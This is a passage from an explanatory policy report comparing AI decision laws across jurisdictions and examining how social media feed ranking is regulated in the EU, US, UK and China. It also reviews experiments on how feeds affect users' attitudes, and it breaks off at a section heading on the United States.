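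The Act exempts AI that serves only national defence or national security. Its maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A company that neglects its risk management can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, so it will not normally impose fines before late January 2027.

### China and Canada

China has no general AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and facial recognition. This lets it respond quickly to a new product, but software that doesn't match any of the named technologies can fall outside these rules. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists a third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework among the developments of September 2026.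 Earlier versions were non-binding guidance.

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, organisations must assess how automated decision-making will affect people before using it, and they may not use it to charge customers unreasonably different prices. People can demand an explanation of any such decision that has a major effect on their rights, and can refuse it if software made it alone. This right of refusal applies under much the same conditions as Article 22 of the GDPR.

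Canada has binding rules on automated decisions for federal departments but no nationwide AI-specific rules for companies. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies whether software makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one, but it does not cover national security systems. Departments must first complete an impact assessment, and the required safeguards increase with the assessed impact. The directive is a government policy, not a statute, and compliance is supervised by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration.

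Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated companies' high-impact systems, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Provincial law protects some people. In Quebec, a company must tell a customer when it makes a decision about her solely by automated means, and must explain the reasons if she asks.

### The Council of Europe's convention

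The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States signed in September 2024, along with the UK and the EU. The treaty does not bind a state that has signed but not ratified it.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States must assess these risks, keep enough information for affected people to contest a decision, and provide effective remedies and independent oversight. These duties apply in full to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf.

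States have more freedom with other private companies. They must "address" the risks these companies create, but they can do so either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". A state could therefore ratify the convention without giving a bank's customers the protections it gives benefit claimants. Each state must declare which option it has chosen, so other states can at least see and criticise the choice.

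States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, though these activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations. The convention does not cover national defence at all. For the activities it does cover, states report to a conference of the parties, which cannot fine anyone or compensate a victim.

### The jurisdictions compared

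| Law | Decisions covered | Trigger | Enforcer | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Listed uses in eight fields | Intended purpose | National authorities | Excluded |
| Colorado | Seven fields, with wide exemptions for insurers and health care | Output materially influences the decision | Attorney general | Not covered |
| California | Five fields, larger businesses only | No real human involvement | Privacy agency, attorney general | Not covered |
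| Texas | A few banned uses | Mostly harmful intent | Attorney general | Not covered |
| UK data protection law | Any decision with serious effects | No meaningful human involvement | Data protection regulator | Exempt where defence requires it |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | About ten fields | Field of use and significant risk | Science ministry | Excluded if solely for defence or security |
| China's data protection law | Automated decisions about individuals | For refusal, major effect and no human decision | Internet regulator and other authorities | No specific rules |
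| Canada's directive | Federal administrative decisions | Software makes or supports the decision | Treasury Board | National security systems excluded |
| Council of Europe convention | Mainly public-sector AI that affects rights | Possible interference with rights | States, reporting to each other | Excluded |

Adding a person to the process can exempt a decision from the rules in California and the UK, and can remove the right to refuse it in China. It makes much less difference in Colorado or under Canada's directive. Much of the protection is also not yet in full effect. In early December 2026, the EU's high-risk duties, Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions did not yet apply, and South Korea was not normally imposing fines.

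None of these general AI laws covers military use. The EU and South Korea expressly exclude it, the Council of Europe excludes national defence, and American state laws cannot direct the federal armed forces. The preamble to the EU's AI Act justifies the exclusion partly by describing international law as a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new US Congress will examine the limits on the military's use of AI. Hearings could make those limits better known, but Congress would have to pass legislation to make them binding.

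## Who regulates the ranking of social media posts?

Most general AI laws do not cover social media feeds. The EU's AI Act does not list them as high-risk, and Colorado's law excludes product recommendations and content moderation. The rules that do apply come from laws on online platforms, consumer protection and child safety. In the United States, much depends on pending lawsuits.

### How a feed is ranked

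A recommender system ranks posts afresh each time a user opens or refreshes the app. It first narrows the pool of posts to a shortlist. Twitter, now X, said in 2023 that its system cut hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500 for each user. A model then predicts how the user would react to each shortlisted post. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. Finally, it applies other rules, such as removing banned material and spacing out posts by the same author.

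Suppose a platform gives 10 points for a click, 0.1 points for each second of viewing and 50 points for a reply. For one user, the model predicts the following about three posts.

| Post | Chance of a click | Expected viewing time | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political argument | 20% | 20 seconds | 6% | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| Cooking video | 10% | 40 seconds | 1% | 1 + 4 + 0.5 = 5.5 |
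| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 5 seconds | 2% | 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5 |

The political argument ranks first, although the user is more likely to click on her friend's photo. If the engineers cut the weight of a reply from 50 to 10, the scores become 4.6, 5.1 and 3.7, and the cooking video moves to the top. Real weights can be just as lopsided. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

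Whatever the user does next becomes data for the next prediction. If she watches the cooking video to the end, the model will predict that she is likely to watch similar ones and will tend to rank them higher.

### Why a ranking is not a decision about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Placing a cooking video second in a feed has no such effect on the viewer. The viewer did not apply for anything, so a reviewer would have no refusal to overturn. Any harm comes from thousands of placements over months, and Article 22 provides no obvious way to assess their combined effect.

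The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to give a user its reasons for demoting their post if the post is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. In 2024 an Amsterdam court also applied Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, to X. The platform had made a user's account hard to find after its software flagged one of his posts, and the court accepted that this affected him significantly because he used X for his work. But neither law gives users a right to an explanation when a post simply gets a low ranking score.

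The most important decision about a feed is which signals to use to rank posts and how much weight to give each. That decision affects all users at once without singling anyone out, so laws written for cases where an applicant is refused something do not cover it.

### The amendment dropped from the AI Act

The European Parliament tried to regulate how platforms rank posts through the AI Act. Its negotiating position of June 2023 added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list. The Parliament cited the number of people who use these platforms and the platforms' possible influence on public opinion and elections. The platforms would have had to document their ranking systems, examine the training data, keep logs and arrange human oversight.

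Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position contained this item, and negotiators left it out of their December 2023 compromise. The main argument against it was that the DSA already required the same platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommender systems. The AI Act's requirements would also have suited feeds poorly, because there is no correct order of posts to test a feed against, whereas a company can test whether a credit model predicts defaults accurately.

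The loss now looks smaller than it did in 2023 because the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027, whereas the largest platforms have had to comply with the DSA since August 2023. The AI Act lists systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but a feed built to keep people watching would not normally have that purpose, even if it changed how some of them voted.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

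Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms, except small ones, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. A platform must name the most significant criteria and explain why some matter more than others, but it does not have to publish the weight given to each. In the example above, the platform could truthfully list clicks, viewing time and replies as its criteria, and a reader still could not work out why political arguments kept coming first.

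Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, such as one that shows posts in chronological order. This feed need not be the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Facebook and Instagram users back to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought the case, and Meta said it would appeal.

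Articles 34 and 35 impose more ambitious duties. A very large platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. The assessment must consider how the recommender system contributes to them. The platform must then reduce the risks it finds with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the ranking.

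The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates ranking as a system, which suits a harm that builds up over many posts. But the platform makes the first assessment of the risks of its own feed. Outside auditors check that assessment afterwards, and researchers can request data. Users cannot ask for a person to review their feed the way someone refused a loan can ask for a human assessment.

Article 28 of the DSA also requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on this in July 2025. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) says the guidelines advise platforms to adapt recommender systems so that minors see less harmful content, and to switch off features that encourage excessive use. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington,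 considers them the first regulatory framework to separate implicit signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from what users explicitly say they want.

### The findings against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the Digital Services Act (DSA). In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more and more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

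The Commission considers that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm leads users into rabbit holes, as Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires, or take effective measures against them, as Article 35 requires. TikTok tries to diversify the feed, but the Commission thinks users still see similar videos too often. It also found that pressing the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's stated choice, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

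*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission's investigators examined some 20,000 videos and consulted psychiatrists, psychologists and system design specialists. The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, so the Commission could not simply have told TikTok to delete them. Its case is about TikTok showing users such videos repeatedly, and officials said they did not need the exact algorithm to prove it. They said that, as far as they knew, the action was the first of its kind anywhere.

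TikTok's risk report for 2025 supports the first ground. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows that the company recognised the danger of what it calls "Concentrated Content", but rated it only as part of a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers extended use, dangerous challenges and social comparison. TikTok rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals don't show whether the safeguard against repetition works, because that safeguard deals with videos that TikTok allows. The report also doesn't specify how many similar videos in a row TikTok considers too many.

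The second ground may be harder to prove because the Commission has to show that the safeguards are inadequate, not just that TikTok measured them badly. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which means outsiders cannot check its results for now. TikTok can see the investigation file and reply. It has called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

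If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that a fine could come in 2027 and that the Commission is investigating similar effects on Facebook and Instagram. The finding was the Commission's third against TikTok in 2026, after one in February on addictive design and another in July on the protection of minors.

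The changes the Commission wants may matter more than the fine. It suggests that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time alone would not be enough. In the earlier example, the cooking video would drop from second place to last, but the political argument would stay on top because of its clicks and replies. The effect would depend largely on how far explicit preferences also replaced clicks and replies.

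### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. This proposal and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative part, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

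Article 17 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let users switch off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for returning every day. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). This matters for feeds because users spend time on them but seldom buy anything.

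A breach of these duties would automatically count as an unfair practice. For widespread infringements, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law &amp; Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply twelve months after the law entered into force. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so the rules probably won't apply for some time.

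Digital rights campaigners want more than the option to turn off attention-maximising features. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable these features by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves. She works for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, and fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Because the figure covers only people who already wanted action, it is weak evidence of what consumers in general prefer.

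The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, also objects to the whole category of addictive features. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause it. ITIF (2026) adds that books and television might also be addictive by the Commission's definition. This is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but a weaker criticism of an off switch, because people may reasonably want to turn off a feature that wastes their evenings even if it doesn't make them ill.

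The Commission's impact assessment estimates the benefits of the proposed law at €13.7 billion a year and the continuing cost to companies at €678 million, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026). The benefits include the value of time that consumers lose. Without it, the estimate is €88.4 billion for 2025 to 2035, or between €8 billion and €9 billion a year, which is still far more than the costs. These totals cover everything in the proposal, including subscriptions and video games, so they do not show what changing feeds alone would achieve.

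Article 17 would probably do little to change the ranking for adults. A user who turned off autoplay would have to tap to start each video, but the same model could still select the next one.

### The KIDS Act proposal

The EU KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would directly change how platforms rank posts for anyone under 18. Under Article 10, platforms would have to give primary weight to the preferences a minor states and disable, by default, recommendations based on implicit signals such as viewing time. They could not use personal data collected outside the service. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) adds that platforms would have to evaluate their feeds for quality, safety and mental health outcomes, and protect minors from content that becomes risky through repetition. Commission officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation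 directly inspired the limit on engagement signals.

Article 9 would ban designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, including autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. This ban is stricter than the off switch for adults. Parts of the article would turn the non-binding 2025 guidelines into law.

Another part of the proposal, which has been the focus of public attention, bars children under 15 from opening their own accounts on risky services. Parents could set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with at most one hour of use a day. A recommender system based on profiling is enough to make a service risky. *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, a legal analysis by Dreyer from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, concludes that every major platform meets at least one of the criteria for a risky service. The proposal excludes messaging services, though Dreyer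 notes that many of the risks from contact with strangers arise there. The European Parliament had asked for a higher minimum age of 16, with parental consent allowed from 13. Its resolution, summarised in the Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*, also called for a ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors.

The strongest objections concern privacy. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, Schmon (2026) warns in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the law would put services behind age gates, expand intrusive age checks and weaken everyone's privacy. The law would affect adults because platforms would have to apply the children's rules to every user they had not established to be over 18. An adult who refused to prove her age would keep the children's feed, which some adults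 might prefer, but she could also lose her existing account if the platform could not establish that she was at least 15. A law that set the same feed rules for all users would avoid this loss of privacy, which comes from tying the ranking rules to age.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA. People who believe a feed harmed them have to sue, and platforms have two main defences.

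Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. Courts disagree about whether this also protects the decision to recommend a post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that it does, because arranging other people's material is part of publishing it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendation of a video was its own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. TikTok had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case on other grounds.

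The other defence is the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that limited how platforms moderate content. The majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave.

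These two defences are in tension, because a platform that invokes Section 230 argues that the material is somebody else's, while one that invokes the First Amendment argues that its selection of the material is its own speech.

### Recent American cases

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman known as K.G.M. and awarded $6 million. She had accused them of making Instagram and YouTube addictive. According to 张, jurors heard testimony that she had used social media for up to 16 hours a day as a teenager, and she told the court that filters and recommended content had worsened her anxieties about her appearance. The companies are appealing.

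Her lawyers challenged the design of the products rather than particular posts, which helped them get past Section 230. That approach also makes the verdict uncertain evidence about ranking, because the jury heard about several features together and the award does not show how much harm jurors attributed to the recommender system. The $6 million award is trivial for either company, but many similar claims are pending. 张 also reports that four states, including California and Colorado, are seeking $1.4 trillion from Meta over the effects of its design on minors.

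California's SB 976, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers most feeds that select posts using information about the user, including past behaviour. Platforms may still show posts from accounts that the minor has chosen to follow, so a simple chronological feed is legal. Until the end of 2026, the ban applies only when a platform knows that the user is a minor. From January 2027, platforms must reasonably determine who is an adult.

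NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged SB 976 soon after it passed. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let most of the law stand but blocked a rule on hiding the number of likes. The judges reasoned that feeds differ, so NetChoice could not show that restricting them would usually violate the First Amendment. In August 2026 a federal court again refused to block the law, and a new appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so parents cannot sue platforms under it.

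In May 2022 a white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, YouTube's owner and other companies, arguing that their algorithms had fed the gunman racist material and helped to radicalise him. In July 2025 a state appeals court voted three to two to dismiss the claims. The majority held that Section 230 protects the companies if the recommendations count as other people's content, and that the First Amendment protects them if the recommendations count as their own. The dissenting judges considered the feed a product designed to hold attention, and held that a company can be liable for it as for any other defective product. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled on the case in November 2026, so the 2025 opinions are still useful for their arguments but are no longer the final ruling.

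### Is a ranking protected speech?

The argument for protecting feed ranking as speech compares platforms to newspaper editors. A newspaper chooses its front page partly by predicting what readers want, and it keeps its free-speech rights however accurate those predictions are. The weights in a feed also express judgements, for example that a reply is worth more than a click. If governments could regulate the order of posts freely, they could favour their own supporters and present this as a safety measure. The platforms feared something similar from Texas and Florida, whose legislators believed that platforms were suppressing conservative views.

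Opponents of First Amendment protection reply that an engagement-based feed expresses no message, because the engineers never see most of the posts and the software would promote the opposite opinion if it held the user's attention longer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, wrote separately that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that only shows users whatever it predicts they will like. Even if a ranking is speech, a law that ignores the content of posts might survive, because courts review it less strictly than a law that targets opinions.

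Real feeds are difficult to classify because they combine both approaches. TikTok, for example, ranks videos by predicted interest but also demotes some for what they contain. It would be sensible for the law to treat these two steps differently. A rule against using a child's viewing time as a signal leaves a platform free to promote or demote any subject, while a rule requiring political balance limits that freedom. By that standard, SB 976 has a reasonable chance of being upheld, although it also restricts the use of other information about a child, and the courts have not yet settled the test.

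### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Online Safety Act has set duties for children's feeds since July 2025. Codes from Ofcom, the communications regulator, require services whose recommender systems pose a significant risk to filter children's feeds to remove material such as pornography and the promotion of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also reduce the prominence of some other harmful content and let children say what they don't want to see. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These duties focus on types of content, so a stream of individually harmless videos about dieting would be harder to challenge than under the DSA. The government also plans to ban social media for under-16s, and the legislation could pass by the end of 2026, according to 张.

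China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022, under provisions that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies. Companies must tell users that they use such algorithms, and must offer either recommendations that ignore personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. As written, this requirement covers more companies than Article 38 of the DSA, which applies only to very large platforms. Companies must also let users delete the labels that the system has attached to them. The provisions also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

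Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the regulator within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's own assessment of its safety. In August 2022 the regulator published a first list of 30 filings, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The public versions of the filings are short summaries.

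The state also uses the same provisions to control content. They require companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and to display approved material prominently on home pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. In September 2025 the regulator announced penalties against Xiaohongshu, a popular social app, because trivial celebrity news had appeared near the top of its trending list. The regulator did not have to show that the news had harmed anyone. Chinese users can switch off a personalised feed, but the state still influences what they see instead.

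## What can outsiders learn about a platform's feed?

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), large platforms are the first to assess the risks of their own feeds, and outsiders need some way to check those assessments. This is difficult because every user sees a different feed and the platform can change the ranking at any time without telling anyone.

### Four ways to study a feed

The platform can give researchers its own records or run an experiment with them. Only the platform can see every account and change feeds on phones as well as computers. But the researchers then have to work with the platform's definitions, and may not learn what else it changed during the study.

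Users can also donate data, usually by installing a browser extension that copies the posts in their feed. This data shows what real people see, given the accounts they follow. But the donors are volunteers, and the extensions generally work only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. A copy of a feed also doesn't show how the posts affected the reader.

Researchers can test a feed with automated accounts, which need no volunteers. A researcher might create two identical accounts, then program one to watch every dieting video to the end and the other to skip them. If only the first account's feed fills up with dieting videos, viewing time is the likely reason. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tests for checking compliance with the DSA. It cites a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to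 test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. Small choices, such as the length of each session, can change the results, and automated accounts can't show how a feed affects people's opinions or moods.

Finally, researchers can run an experiment without the platform's consent by using a browser tool that intercepts a real user's feed and reorders it before it reaches the screen. The tool does not work in phone apps, and it cannot show how other people would change their posts if the platform reordered everyone's feed.

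### The experiments run with Meta

In 2020 Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved some consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

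The users with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet their political knowledge, participation and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one) did not change significantly. Of two related experiments on Facebook, one removed reshared posts and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither measurably changed polarization.

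Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta's influence over the agenda had made the researchers less independent. It later emerged that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. As a result, the ranked feed used as the comparison contained less misinformation than usual for part of the study.

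Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around this time. The emergency changes could therefore explain much of the ranked feed's apparent advantage over the chronological feed in filtering out untrustworthy sources, although the estimate uses different data and a slightly different period. Meta said it had been open about the changes, according to Courthouse News, and the researchers who compared the two feeds agreed that readers should not apply their results to algorithms from other periods.

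The collaboration published another null result in July 2026. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing posts by sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. They removed these posts for half of nearly 16,000 users over three months. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney reports in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that exposure fell by about 70%, but that none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed, including belief in false claims.

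Rizoiu points out that the change removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Exposure was also very uneven, with 23% of Facebook users receiving nearly 80% of the content from these sources. The experiment's estimates are less precise for the heaviest users, who were the most exposed to this content.

### Experiments without the platform's help

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) used feeds donated by 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers compared the top ten tweets in each user's ranked feed with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked the user to rate them all in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side,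 by 0.24. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and 0.5 medium.

Users felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets. They also said they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. When the researchers reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and hostile, but mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Relying more on stated preferences, as the European Commission wants TikTok to do, might therefore make political feeds calmer but also more one-sided. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from and measured only immediate reactions.

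*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile posts change how people feel about the other party. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title. In summer 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser tool that used a language model to flag posts expressing several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For a week, the tool moved flagged posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds.

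On a scale from 0 to 100, users who saw fewer flagged posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than a control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to about twice the estimate. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

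X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active US users to stay on one or the other for seven weeks in 2023, with a final sample of 4,965. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarization.

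The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept seeing after turning the ranking off. That fits the data on whom users followed. But only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may react differently from those who keep the default.

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, a feed designed to maximise engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they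 did not post, like or share differently. A third feed gave less weight to toxic posts and very frequent posters. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not carry over to other platforms.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test, in which 9,386 people used a browser tool on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. The researchers tried five alternatives to the platforms' rankings, such as promoting compassionate posts or adding news from reliable sources. On average, these narrowed the gap between users' feelings about the two parties by 1.5 points out of 100. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook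 and Reddit but rose by about 20 seconds a day on X, so a less divisive ranking does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes all the effects of ranking, good and bad. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones, and these effects may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to cause hostility.

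An experiment's results also depend on which feed people used beforehand. Most people in the Meta experiments had used ranked feeds for years, and turning the ranking off did not undo the choices it had already influenced, such as whom to follow. If the explanation from X is right, an experiment that only turns the ranking off can miss the ranking's effects.

The outcomes differ too. The ranked feed on X changed opinions about a current event but not feelings about a party, perhaps because such opinions are easier to change. All the results depend on the platform and the date, because companies keep changing their algorithms.

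None of these experiments measures what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everyone. Politicians and influencers might then change their posts to suit the new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the effect of a better ranking, but they could not test it.

### What a regulator can prove

The evidence is strongest on what rankings promote. On Twitter and Bluesky, ranking by engagement showed users more angry and divisive posts than a chronological feed did. The evidence that this changes people is weaker, and the measured effects are small. But a small average effect can include large effects on a few people. An average shift of two points could mean that everyone moved by two points, or that one person in twenty moved by forty.

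A null result does not show that a feed is safe, especially for users the experiment left out. These experiments studied adults and mostly measured political attitudes, so they provide little evidence on whether repeated dieting videos harm teenagers and would add little to the European Commission's case against TikTok.

Under the DSA, a regulator can establish a breach of the duty to assess and reduce risks without showing harm to a particular person. Solarova and colleagues note that the law sets no fixed standard of evidence for such a breach. An American plaintiff has a harder task because she must show that the feed harmed her, and a population average cannot prove that on its own.

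The companies may already have the most useful evidence, because they routinely test changes to their feeds on large groups of users. Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators demand data and an explanation of how a platform designs and tests its recommender systems.

### Researchers' right to data in the EU

Article 40 also gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms. One is to ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. According to the European Commission, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks.

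To get non-public data, a researcher must become a "vetted researcher". They must meet similar conditions, belong to a research organisation and promise to publish the results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to grant this status. For many of the largest platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough.

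If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would create serious risks for security or confidential information. A platform that asks for changes must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Researchers can request data about how a recommender system works, but Article 40 does not oblige a platform to run a new experiment for them.

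This second route opened on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) lists mental health and risks to minors among the subjects the route covers, so it could help fill the main gap left by the experiments. The Commission and national regulators have met with the platforms to support the first requests, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*. The data from all the experiments described above predate the route, so they cannot show how well it works.

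There have already been disputes over researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request this data. That December it fined X €120 million for breaches of the DSA that included obstructing researchers' access.

### The position in the United States

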